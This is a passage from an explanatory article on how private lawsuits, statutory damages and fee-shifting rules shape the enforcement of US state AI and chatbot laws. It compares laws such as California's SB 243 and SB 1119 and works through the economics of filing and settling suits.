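# Private lawsuits and attorney's fee awards as ways to enforce AI laws

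## What private lawsuits and fee awards do for a statute

A private right of action lets a private person, and not only a public official, sue over a breach of a statute. US legislators have written such rights into antitrust, civil rights, consumer and privacy laws, and they now argue over whether AI laws should have them too. The alternative is public enforcement, in which a government body brings the cases. In US states, that body is usually the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. A statute can also allow both. A right to sue is of little use to a person who would spend more on a lawyer than the case could bring in, so fee rules, which determine who pays the lawyers, greatly affect whether people use the right.

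### One missing notice, two routes

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, a program that maintains a personal relationship with users over many conversations. A software update deletes the notice telling users that they are not talking to a human, and the company takes ten days to restore it. During that time, 20,000 people use the chatbot in New York and another 20,000 in California. Both states require the notice. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires it at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires it if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it is human.

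In New York, users cannot sue under the law, but the attorney general may ask a court for an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it) and for civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Manatt's guide *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The attorney general's office first has to learn of the missing notice, probably from a complaint. It then has to decide that the case is worth the staff's time, establish when the notice disappeared, and file suit or negotiate a settlement. If all of that happens, the company faces at most $150,000 for its ten days without the notice. The money goes into a state suicide prevention fund rather than to the users, who get only an assurance that the notice will stay.

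A supervisor could easily decide not to pursue such a case. State officials do sue chatbot companies, but over more serious conduct. In May 2026 Pennsylvania asked a court to stop Character.AI's chatbots from posing as doctors, as Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a suit in which Kentucky seeks a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. The complaint cites the suicides of two teenagers and the failure to disclose that the chatbots could assure children they were real. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, based on state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. An office handling cases like these would probably just send a letter about a ten-day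 lapse, if it noticed the lapse at all.

California's Senate Bill 243 lets anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation sue without waiting for an official to act. "Injury in fact" means real harm to that person beyond the violation itself. A plaintiff can seek an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation. Actual damages are the loss a plaintiff can prove. A user who paid $20 for a month's subscription, believing that a person was writing back, could prove perhaps $20. The $1,000 is a form of statutory damages, a sum that the statute fixes for each violation or person and that the defendant owes without proof of loss. According to the law firm ZwillGen, this minimum makes a claim viable even when the economic damage is slight. Judges will have to decide what a user who paid nothing and never wondered who was writing must show to prove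 "injury in fact." The bill has no civil penalties, as the Daily Journal pointed out, so its enforcement depends mainly on lawsuits by users.

A single $1,000 claim matters little to a company, but 20,000 of them total $20 million. A class action makes it practical to seek that sum. One or a few users sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and if the judge approves the class, a single judgment or settlement covers them all. The same ten days could then cost the company at most $150,000 in New York and $20 million in California. The California figure assumes that a court would count one violation per user and find every user injured, which favors the plaintiffs. Still, most of the gap arises because New York's penalty grows with the number of days, while California's damages grow with the number of violations.

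### Who pays for the lawyer

If the user sues alone and a lawyer spends 100 hours on the case at $400 an hour, the bill is $40,000. Under the American rule, the default in American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The user would win $1,000 and end up $39,000 poorer.

A legislature can change that in two ways. Under one-way fee-shifting, a losing defendant pays the plaintiff's lawyers, but a losing plaintiff does not normally pay the defendant's. A user who wins keeps the $1,000, and the company pays the reasonable cost of the user's lawyer. Under two-way fee-shifting, the loser pays the winner's lawyers. If the company would spend $60,000 on its defense, a user with a doubtful case would risk owing that amount to win $1,000, and probably wouldn't sue. Senate Bill 243 uses one-way fee-shifting. It lets an injured person recover fees but does not offer them to a company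 that wins.

The default rule departed from English practice. English courts could award fees to winning plaintiffs from 1278 and to winning defendants from 1607. American federal courts broke with this in 1796, when the Supreme Court, in *Arcambel v. Wiseman*, struck out $1,600 in lawyers' fees that a lower court had counted as damages. In 1853, after complaints that losers were paying exorbitant sums to winners' lawyers, Congress set the amounts a winner could collect: $20 for a jury trial, $10 for a judgment without a jury, and $2.50 for a deposition. The $20 was still in the federal code of 1948. This history comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Alyeska Pipeline Service Co. v. Wilderness Society* (1975), which set the modern form of the rule. By then judges had made a few exceptions. They could charge fees to a party that litigated in bad faith or willfully disobeyed a court order,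 and they could pay a lawyer out of money the lawyer had recovered for a group.

A larger exception had seemed to be on the way since 1968, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Newman v. Piggie Park Enterprises*. Black customers had sued to end racial discrimination at five drive-in restaurants and a sandwich shop in South Carolina, under a part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that allowed injunctions but not damages. The justices reasoned that a plaintiff who wins an injunction also acts for the public, as a "private attorney general", and that few people could afford to do so if they routinely had to pay their own lawyers. The act allowed a reasonable fee to the "prevailing party", which in fee statutes means the side that has won in the sense the statute requires. The Court of Appeals had wanted to award fees only where the restaurants had raised defenses in bad faith and to cause delay.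 The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who obtains the injunction should ordinarily get a fee unless special circumstances would make it unjust.

Some lower courts then began to award fees on the private attorney general theory even where no statute mentioned them. *Alyeska* ended this in the federal courts. The Wilderness Society and two other environmental groups had sued to stop the federal government from issuing permits for the trans-Alaska oil pipeline. They won on a point about the width of the right-of-way, but Congress then changed the law and let the pipeline go ahead. The groups' lawyers had worked 4,455 hours. The Court of Appeals ordered Alyeska, the oil companies' consortium, to pay half of a reasonable fee, reasoning that the groups had vindicated rights of all citizens. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to two.

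The majority's reasoning could almost serve as a checklist for someone drafting a fee provision. Congress had attached fee provisions to dozens of statutes, and their terms differed. Antitrust law made the fee mandatory for a winning plaintiff, while patent law let a judge award one to either side in exceptional cases. If judges created fee awards under other statutes, they would have to rank the statutes by importance, decide whether winning defendants should also collect, and choose whether awards should be mandatory or discretionary. The justices thought Congress should make those choices, and they declined to say whether the American rule was a good one. Congress responded in 1976 with a fee statute for civil rights cases. The Senate report behind it, which a later court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* quotes, called fee awards "an essential remedy" for citizens who could not otherwise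 afford to enforce those laws.

The American rule remains the default, as the U.S. Supreme Court restated in 2021, and most states also follow it. If a state AI law does not address fees, a winning plaintiff should therefore expect no fee award. If the law does include a fee clause, a company normally cannot avoid it by moving the case to federal court, because *Alyeska* confirmed that federal courts should ordinarily apply a state's own fee rule to claims under that state's law.

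### Three sources of a plaintiff's lawyer's pay

Fee-shifting is only one of the ways plaintiffs' lawyers get paid. In the simplest arrangement, the user promises the lawyer a share of the recovery, say a third, and nothing if the case fails. A third of $1,000 is $333, which would not pay for a morning's work, so few lawyers would take the missing-notice case on those terms.

When a lawyer wins money for a whole class, the judge may pay the lawyer out of that money, so that every member bears part of the cost. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boeing Co. v. Van Gemert* (1980). Boeing had given investors too little notice of a deadline for exchanging their bonds for stock worth about three times as much, and those who missed it won a judgment that grew, with interest, to over $7 million. Holders of only about 47 percent of the bonds had claimed their money. Boeing argued that the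 class lawyers, who were asking for about $2 million, should be paid only from the claimed part. The Court allowed the fee to come out of the whole fund, because the absent investors had a right to their share of the money whether or not they claimed it. It saw no conflict with the American rule, because the money already belonged to the class and Boeing paid nothing extra.

When a court orders the defendant to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, the defendant pays them in addition to the plaintiffs' recovery. Judges usually start from the lodestar, which is reasonable hours multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. The table applies all three methods to the missing notice. In this example, each plaintiff wins $1,000, the single client has promised a third of the recovery, the judge grants a quarter of the class fund, and the class lawyers reasonably spent 3,000 hours at $500 an hour.

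| Source of the lawyer's pay | Company pays in total | Plaintiffs keep | Lawyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one client's recovery | $1,000 | $667 | $333 |
| Share of the class fund | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Court-ordered fee in the class case | $21.5 million | $20 million | $1.5 million |

People often use "the fee award" for both a share of a class-action fund and a court-ordered fee, but the two give lawyers different incentives. A share of the fund grows with the size of the fund, however few hours the lawyers worked. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the class lawyers' share was 26.6 percent of the net fund. In *In re Zoom Securities Litigation* (2025), the lawyers requested $28.1 million from a $150 million fund, on a lodestar of about $2.6 million, and the judge remarked on how large the request was relative to the work. A court-ordered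 fee is based on the work done and can exceed what the plaintiffs win.

A fee clause is also the only one of the three that can pay for a suit without money damages. If a user sues only to have the notice restored, there is no money to share or fund to divide. A judge also couldn't charge the cost to everyone who benefits, because the common-fund cases involved small, identifiable groups whose gains a court could trace, and the future users of a chatbot are not such a group. The *Piggie Park* customers were in the same position. If a legislature offers only an injunction and leaves out a fee clause, in effect only plaintiffs with money or with lawyers who work for free can use the statute.

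In a settlement, it can be hard to tell whether the defendant or the class is paying the lawyers. A company may agree to pay the class lawyers separately, which looks like fee-shifting, but it cares mainly about its total bill and might otherwise have offered that money to the class. Eisenberg, Miller and Germano observe that such an agreement removes the usual dispute between the parties over the fee, since the defendant has already accepted a fee up to a stated amount. Class members may object, but they usually have little time, money or access to the facts.

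### How enforcement goes wrong

Over-enforcement is enforcement whose expected cost to defendants exceeds the harm of the conduct, or whose own costs exceed its benefits. An example is a $20 million judgment against a company that left out a notice for ten days, when hardly anyone noticed it was missing. Under-enforcement is enforcement so rare or weak that breaking the law costs a company less than the harm it does. If a missing notice does $1 million of harm and the company faces a one-in-twenty risk of a $150,000 penalty, its expected cost is only $7,500. A strategic settlement is driven more by litigation costs, exposure or fees than by the merits or the interests of the people harmed, as when a company with a sound defense pays $300,000 because a trial would cost it $500,000. A single clause can produce all three against different companies, because private lawyers tend to pick defendants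 who can pay.

### The order of the drafter's decisions

The drafter first has to decide who can enforce the statute, since one that only officials can enforce needs no fee clause for private plaintiffs. Legislators have changed their minds on this. California's earlier bot law, SB 1001, relies on state enforcement, as the National Law Review noted in contrasting it with SB 243. In New York, a bill on chatbot operators' liability lost its private right of action before it passed the state senate in May 2026. The amended text left enforcement to the attorney general, according to the law firm Dechert.

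If a statute lets private people sue, its drafter must next decide whether they can sue over any breach, only over real harm, or only over a provable loss of money. The drafter then sets the amount of damages and whether it applies per person, per violation or per day. Who pays the lawyers should be decided only after that, because large damages multiplied across a class may attract lawyers without a fee clause, while small damages or an injunction alone will not. The drafter can then decide who controls settlement, which depends on the fee arrangement because lawyers whose pay depends on a deal should not be the only ones to judge it.

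Last, the drafter has to provide for suits against the state itself, for instance when a state agency runs the chatbot. Governments have protections against suits and fee awards that companies lack, and the wording of a fee clause can matter more than the size of the claim. Stanford Law School's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) gives a recent example from section 1988, the federal civil rights fee statute. Under that statute, plaintiffs who obtain only a preliminary injunction (a temporary order before final judgment) are not prevailing parties and cannot collect fees, even if the order has given them concrete and irreversible relief.

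## Which AI laws let people sue, and on what terms

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) found that eleven states had passed chatbot laws with much the same content by June 2026. These laws require the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, to disclose that the chatbot is AI, respond when users talk of self-harm, and take extra care with minors. Their enforcement clauses differ far more. Most chatbot bills rely on the state attorney general for enforcement, and some add a private right of action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

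The table compares the main AI laws that states had enacted by mid-September 2026. A dash means that the column does not apply.

| Law | Who may sue | Injury a private plaintiff must show | Damages | Lawyers' fees | Public penalty | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Injured person | Injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Plaintiff may recover them | None | 1 January 2026 |
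| California SB 1119 | Harmed child, or parent on the child's behalf; public prosecutors | Actual harm: above $1,000 if financial, "serious emotional distress" if emotional | Actual damages | Child, parent or prosecutor may recover them | Per affected child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one | 1 July 2027 for private claims |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Injured person | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Court may award them to a winning plaintiff | None | 1 January 2027 |
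| Washington HB 2225 | Injured person; attorney general | Injury to business or property | Actual damages; a judge may treble them, up to a $25,000 cap | Plaintiff may recover them | Civil penalties under the Consumer Protection Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | No one (orders a study) | – | – | – | – | 22 May 2026 |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Attorney general only | – | Damages owed to the child, at least $1,000 per violation | No clause | Criminal prosecution for endangering the welfare of a child | 1 January 2026 |
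| Colorado SB 26-189 | Attorney general only | – | – | – | Up to $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Attorney general only | – | – | – | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, depending on whether the company could cure it | 1 January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Attorney general only | – | – | – | Up to $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general only | – | – | – | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
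| California SB 53 | Attorney general; employees, over retaliation only | Retaliation for whistleblowing | No fixed sum | Court may award them to a winning employee | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |

### From SB 243 to SB 1119

California Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 243, with its minimum of $1,000 per violation, on 13 October 2025. On 10 September 2026 he approved SB 1119, "Adam's Law", also by state senator Steve Padilla. The new law protects children far more than SB 243 does, but gives them a narrower right to sue.

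The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets a child who suffers "an actual harm", or a parent acting for that child, seek actual damages, an injunction and attorney's fees. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", but physical harm has no threshold. There are no statutory damages, so a family that proves a violation but no harm receives no damages. The law also bars private claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which otherwise lets people who have lost money sue a business for breaking another statute.

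Families can sue over only some of the new duties. They can sue over the crisis protocol, safeguards such as usage reminders, default settings such as a two-hour daily limit, the notice that the chatbot is AI, and the duty to take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behavior, from encouraging self-harm to excessive flattery. They cannot sue over the required risk assessments, the independent audits, or the limits on advertising to children and selling their data. California's public prosecutors (the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers) can enforce all the new duties.

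Suppose the company in the missing-notice example has the same ten-day lapse after July 2027, and 2,000 of its 20,000 California users are children. A child who lost a $20 subscription falls well short of the $1,000 threshold, and a child who was only misled has no claim under SB 1119. If the lapse was negligent, however, a prosecutor could seek up to $5,000 for each affected child, or $10 million in total. SB 1119 provides a larger fixed sum than SB 243 did, but in public suits instead of private ones.

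Prosecutors also have more reason to bring such a case and are more likely to hear about it. Penalties go to the office that won them, except those won by the attorney general, which go into a special law enforcement fund. By January 2028, the attorney general must set up a public mechanism for complaints about companion chatbots. Starting in 2029, operators must commission audits and send the attorney general a summary, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general can demand the full audit report for cause. Reports submitted that way are confidential, so a family's lawyer could not get a copy just by asking the attorney general's office.

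SB 1119 removes the duties in SB 243 that applied only to known minors, but it keeps the general notice and the suicide-prevention protocol. Its remedies also add to those under other laws. A child misled by a missing notice could therefore still try to claim $1,000 under SB 243 by showing injury in fact. Drafters who want a new, narrower right to replace an older one must state that in the bill.

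As written, SB 1119 also leaves a gap in the first six months of 2027, when neither the old duties toward minors nor most of the new ones apply. California bills normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, and nothing in SB 1119 delays the removal of the old duties, but most of the new ones don't start until July 1, 2027.

The change grew out of Newsom's veto of AB 1064, which the legislature also passed in 2025. The bill would have barred companion chatbots from being offered to children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, Newsom objected to an approach that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people. He promised to work on a bill the following year that built on SB 243. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, became a coauthor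 of SB 1119. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to a press release from Padilla's office.

SB 1119 probably has a narrower right to sue because its duties are broader. SB 243 required a few things that a company can check, such as whether a notice appears. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" against flattery "disproportionate to the context", which people will judge differently. If 2,000 children each received ten such messages, and each message counted as a $1,000 violation, the company would face a $20 million claim without proof that anyone was harmed. SB 243 had already drawn attention for its potential to produce significant damage claims, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

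### Oregon and Washington

Oregon and Washington passed similar companion chatbot laws in March 2026. The text of Washington's law provides no statutory damages, as Morgan Lewis (2026) found, although Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) cites both laws as letting individuals sue for them.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) lets an injured individual recover the greater of actual damages or "statutory damages of $1,000 for each violation". The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) sets no damages amount. It makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which provides for an injunction, actual damages and attorney's fees. Mondaq explains that a judge may also increase the award to as much as three times the actual damages, with a cap of $25,000.

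If 20,000 users in each state did not receive the notice, and each had lost a $20 subscription, the Oregon users could claim $20 million for one violation each. The Washington users could claim $400,000, or $1.2 million if a judge tripled every award. Washington's fee clause matters more because a single user's claim there would be worth at most $60.

The two states also differ on what counts as an injury. Oregon accepts "injury in fact" as an alternative to a loss of money or property. Washington's Consumer Protection Act covers injury to business or property, and the state's courts have not treated emotional distress as either. But the legislature's findings in HB 2225 concern emotional dependency, sexual content and self-harm among minors. A Washington teenager who became dependent on a chatbot but lost no money would have to rely on the attorney general or on an injury claim such as negligence.

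Oregon's law has the opposite weakness. According to the law firm Miller Nash, it does not provide for enforcement by the attorney general, so nobody can use the act to enforce a duty if breaking it injures no one. For example, operators must publish a yearly count of the users they referred to crisis services, but a user would struggle to show any injury if a company never published it.

Oregon's law also does not define "violation", and Morgan Lewis warns that claims could accumulate with each instance of noncompliance. The law requires a reminder to minors at least every three hours, so a 15-year-old who chatted for nine hours without one might have a claim for one violation ($1,000) or three ($3,000). The same uncertainty over how to count violations proved expensive under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law.

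Fees are slightly less certain in Oregon than in California. California's SB 243 lists attorney's fees among what an injured person may recover. Oregon's law provides that a court "may award" them to a prevailing plaintiff, which leaves the decision to the judge. Both laws use one-way fee-shifting, so they provide fees only for plaintiffs.

### Tennessee's $150,000 and New Hampshire's title

As introduced, Tennessee's SB 1493 would have let a person harmed by an AI system choose between actual damages and "liquidated damages" of $150,000, a preset sum that would have worked like statutory damages (bill text reproduced in PPC Land, 2026). The $150,000 provision never became law. A plaintiff could also have sought punitive damages and attorney's fees, and a judge could have ordered the company to stop operating the AI until it corrected the problem. The bill would also have made it a felony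 to knowingly train an AI in ways that might cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide.

Legislators then replaced all of this with a study. The enacted version requires the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) to report on artificial intelligence by 31 January 2027, according to the bill-tracking website FastDemocracy. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) confirms that SB 1493 became a study bill and that only one chatbot bill setting rules for companies passed that session. The LegiList summary of SB 1493 still describes the $150,000, which may explain the confusion.

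The bill that did pass, SB 1580, bars AI from posing as a qualified mental health professional. Breaking this ban counts as a violation of the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act and carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000. The official bill summary, which LexBlog quotes, lists private rights of action among that act's remedies. Tennesseans have therefore been able to sue over a chatbot that poses as a therapist since 1 July 2026, on the ordinary terms of state consumer law.

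New Hampshire's HB 143 probably doesn't let individuals sue, although its title refers to "creating a private right of action" and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) lists it as creating one. The body of the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 143* (2025) makes a chatbot company liable "to a child", or to a parent or other representative, for at least $1,000 per violation, but it gives the attorney general "the sole right of action". A parent's lawyer could argue that liability to a child implies a right to sue, but the word "sole" leaves little room for that argument.

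Whether the child gets any money therefore depends on an official's decision. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 90 days to fix the problem, and cannot sue if the company provides satisfactory assurances, in which case the child gets nothing under the statute. The act also makes the same conduct a crime, endangering the welfare of a child. Either kind of case would be hard to prove, because the company must know, when it directs a message to a child, that the message is meant to encourage the child to do something such as use drugs or attempt suicide imminently. A company whose software writes millions of messages will seldom know that about a particular message.

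### Laws that only officials can enforce

Colorado passed the country's best-known general AI statute in 2024 and replaced it before its main provisions took effect. The new act, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by x.AI delays it.

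A person who gets an adverse decision can demand an explanation, correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. If the company ignores the request, the person can complain to the attorney general but, as the privacy group EPIC stresses, cannot sue. The National Law Review reports a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation. A lender that sent no explanations to 500 rejected applicants would face up to $10 million if each one counted as a violation.

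Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, too, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company 60 days' notice to cure the violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not cure. New York also leaves enforcement of its AI companion law to the attorney general.

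New York made the same choice for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists its RAISE Act and a 2026 amendment as enacted. As amended, the act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. A private right to sue based on injury would rarely help here, because nobody can show a personal loss from a developer's failure to publish its safety plan until a catastrophe happens.

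California's SB 53 imposes similar duties on frontier developers, and only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking them. The only private suit the law allows is by employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger. A judge can order the employer to pay a successful employee's attorney's fees, but the employee cannot use the suit to collect damages for the safety failure itself. The suit helps public enforcement by protecting the people most likely to tell the attorney general what went wrong inside the company.

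### Federal preemption and federal liability bills

Congress could override many of these clauses through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. TACIR notes that President Trump has issued an executive order that seeks to preempt most state AI regulation, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court that existing federal law conflicts with the statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new law.

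Several proposals would preempt state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would do so for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would apply to state laws related to AI development.

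That wording would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than the chatbot laws. A duty to show users a notice applies to whoever offers the chatbot and has little to do with how a developer built the model. SB 1119 is harder to classify. It requires an operator to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and a company could argue that this regulates development.

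A September 2026 Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies, letting the federal government block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. In ordinary negligence law, a person injured by a breach can sue, but Congress could let only a federal agency enforce a statutory duty. If Congress did that while overriding state law, users could lose their state claims without gaining federal ones.

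The House's SECURE Data Act, a general privacy bill, pairs strong preemption of state laws with no private right of action, according to the law firm FKKS (2026), so the combination is realistic. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers and would leave room for stronger state laws.

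Bills about chatbots and children have moved furthest. The KIDS Act has passed the House and the CHATBOT Act has passed a Senate committee, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). Lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI in mid-September 2026 than before, but McDaniel (2026) cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might not come quickly. A state drafter can prepare by separating operators' duties from any duties of model developers and adding a severability clause, as SB 1119 and HB 2225 do, so that the rest of the act can survive if a court strikes down one part.

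## When a suit is worth filing and what it settles for

Someone considering a lawsuit must weigh an uncertain gain against a legal bill. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) sets out the basic economic model of that decision. The model uses the plaintiff's chance of winning (p), the damages (D), and the litigation costs of the plaintiff (Cp) and the defendant (Cd). For now, assume that both sides know all four quantities and care only about the average result in money.

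The plaintiff wins D with probability p and, under the American rule, always pays Cp. Under the other two fee rules, the plaintiff pays legal costs only after losing, which happens with probability 1 − p. The last column of the table gives the value of p at which the expected gain under each rule is zero.

| Fee rule | Plaintiff's expected gain | Break-even chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| American rule | pD − Cp | Cp / D |
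| One-way fee-shifting | pD − (1 − p)Cp | Cp / (D + Cp) |
| Two-way fee-shifting | pD − (1 − p)(Cp + Cd) | (Cp + Cd) / (D + Cp + Cd) |

Suppose a chatbot user has a $1,000 claim and a 60 percent chance of winning. The user's lawyer would cost $20,000, and the company would spend $30,000 on its defense. Under the American rule, the user pays the lawyer win or lose and expects $600 from the judgment, so suing loses $19,400 on average. Under one-way fee-shifting, the company pays the user's lawyer if the user wins. The user still has a 40 percent chance of owing the $20,000, which averages $8,000, so suing loses $7,400 on average. Under this rule, the suit is worth filing only if the chance of winning is above 95 percent. A user with screenshots showing that a notice was missing might be that sure, but one who has to prove that a company failed to take "reasonable measures" almost never will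 be.

Two-way fee-shifting also produces a loss of $19,400 here, the same as the American rule. It is better for a plaintiff than the American rule only when p is higher than the defendant's share of the total costs, and here both are 60 percent ($30,000 of $50,000). The user would prefer the two-way rule with a stronger case and the American rule with a weaker one.

If 10,000 users with the same claim sue together at a total cost of $1 million, the cost per user falls from $20,000 to $100. They can expect $6 million from the judgment, for an expected gain of $5 million without any fee clause. One-way fee-shifting would add $600,000 to that gain, but the suit is worth filing without it.

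In practice the lawyer often decides whether to file. A lawyer working for a share of the recovery bears the full cost of the suit but receives only part of the gain, and so, as Shavell points out, may refuse cases that would be worth more to the clients than they cost. If the fee is a quarter of the recovery, the lawyer for these 10,000 users needs a 40 percent chance of winning to cover the $1 million cost. At 30 percent, the expected recovery would exceed the cost by $2 million, but the lawyer would expect to lose $250,000.

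### The settlement range

Shavell cites figures showing that over 96 percent of civil cases in state courts ended without a trial, as did almost 98 percent of those in federal courts in fiscal year 2001. Some of these cases were dismissed rather than settled. Because so few cases reach trial, a statute's cost to a company depends mostly on how much cases settle for.

A plaintiff should accept any offer above the expected gain from trial, so the formulas in the table also give the lowest acceptable settlement. The most the defendant should pay is its expected loss at trial, including its own costs. This is pD + Cd under the American rule, pD + pCp + Cd under one-way fee-shifting, and p(D + Cp + Cd) under two-way fee-shifting. The next table applies these formulas to the single claim, the class claim, and a weak class claim with a 5 percent chance of winning. The company would spend $2 million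 defending either class case.

| Claim | American rule | One-way fee-shifting | Two-way fee-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, p = 0.6 | −$19,400 to $30,600 | −$7,400 to $42,600 | −$19,400 to $30,600 |
| Class, p = 0.6 | $5 million to $8 million | $5.6 million to $8.6 million | $4.8 million to $7.8 million |
| Class, p = 0.05 | −$500,000 to $2.5 million | −$450,000 to $2.55 million | −$2.35 million to $650,000 |

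If the two sides agree on p, the settlement range is always as wide as their combined costs, because settling saves those costs. The fee rule only moves the range up or down. One-way fee-shifting raises both ends by pCp, which makes strong claims more expensive to settle and hardly affects weak ones. Two-way fee-shifting sharply lowers the price of weak claims. The most the company would pay to settle the weak class claim falls from $2.5 million to $650,000, assuming somebody on the plaintiffs' side could pay a $2 million defense bill.

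Cases go to trial when the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. A settlement is possible only if the gap between their estimates of p, multiplied by the amount at stake, is no larger than their combined costs. The amount at stake is D under the American rule, D + Cp under one-way fee-shifting, and D + Cp + Cd under two-way fee-shifting, so the same disagreement is more likely to prevent a settlement when fees are shifted. In one of Shavell's examples, the damages are $100,000, the plaintiff's costs are $50,000 and the defendant's are $40,000. The plaintiff estimates an 80 percent chance of winning, while the defendant puts it at 30 percent. Under the American rule, they can settle for anything between $30,000 and $70,000. Under two-way fee-shifting, the plaintiff wants at least $62,000 and the defendant will pay at most $57,000, so they go to trial. Under one-way fee-shifting,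 the same figures give a range of $70,000 to $85,000, so they would settle for more than under the American rule.

### Paying to end a weak claim

The weak class claim would bring in $500,000 on average and cost $1 million to litigate. Economists call this a negative value suit, and defendants call many such cases nuisance suits. If the company were sure the lawyers would drop the case before trial, it would have no reason to pay, even though fighting to the end would cost it $2.5 million on average. To get a settlement, the lawyers therefore need a credible threat to go on. Shavell describes three ways a weak claim can still bring in money.

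The first, from Lucian Bebchuk's 1996 work, is that lawyers spend their money in stages. Suppose the class lawyers must spend $600,000 before trial and $400,000 at trial, while the company must spend $1 million at each stage. Once the lawyers have spent the first $600,000, a trial would cost them another $400,000 and bring in $500,000 on average, so they would go to trial. On the eve of trial, the class would accept anything above $100,000 and the company would pay up to $1.5 million. If they split the difference, they settle for $800,000, which makes the first $600,000 worth spending. The company can work this out when it receives the complaint, and paying $1 million at once, twice the expected judgment, is cheaper for it than spending $1 million on preparation and then $800,000 on a settlement.

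A meritless suit can also be profitable when filing is cheap and defending is expensive, a situation Rosenberg and Shavell analyzed in 1985. Suppose filing costs 10, a defendant that doesn't respond owes 100, and a defendant that spends 30 on its defense is certain to win. The defendant would still rather settle for 25 than spend 30, and any settlement above 10 gives the plaintiff a profit. Mass demand letters under California's 1967 wiretap law raise the same problem, since a company may find it cheaper to pay than to have a lawyer examine the claim.

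People with weak claims can also get settlements if the defendant can't tell them from people with strong ones. Shavell imagines 90 plaintiffs who have each lost 100 and 10 who have each lost 20, with a trial costing any plaintiff 30 and the defendant 25. The 10 wouldn't go to trial, but the defendant doesn't know which ones they are. Offering everyone 70 costs it 70 per plaintiff, while offering nothing costs it an average of 112.5 per plaintiff, because the other 90 would go to trial. So it settles with all 100 plaintiffs. If more than 44 percent of the claims were weak, however, it would do better to offer nothing, and the people with strong claims would have to go to trial to get paid.

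A nuisance suit in this sense can rest on a sound claim, if the class suffered a small harm that costs more to prove than the claim is worth. Shavell argues that paying such plaintiffs can be useful, since companies otherwise have little reason to avoid small harms. Payments to people who suffered no harm have no such benefit, and they make companies overly cautious or keep them from offering services whose benefits exceed their costs.

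### Expected sanctions and private enforcers

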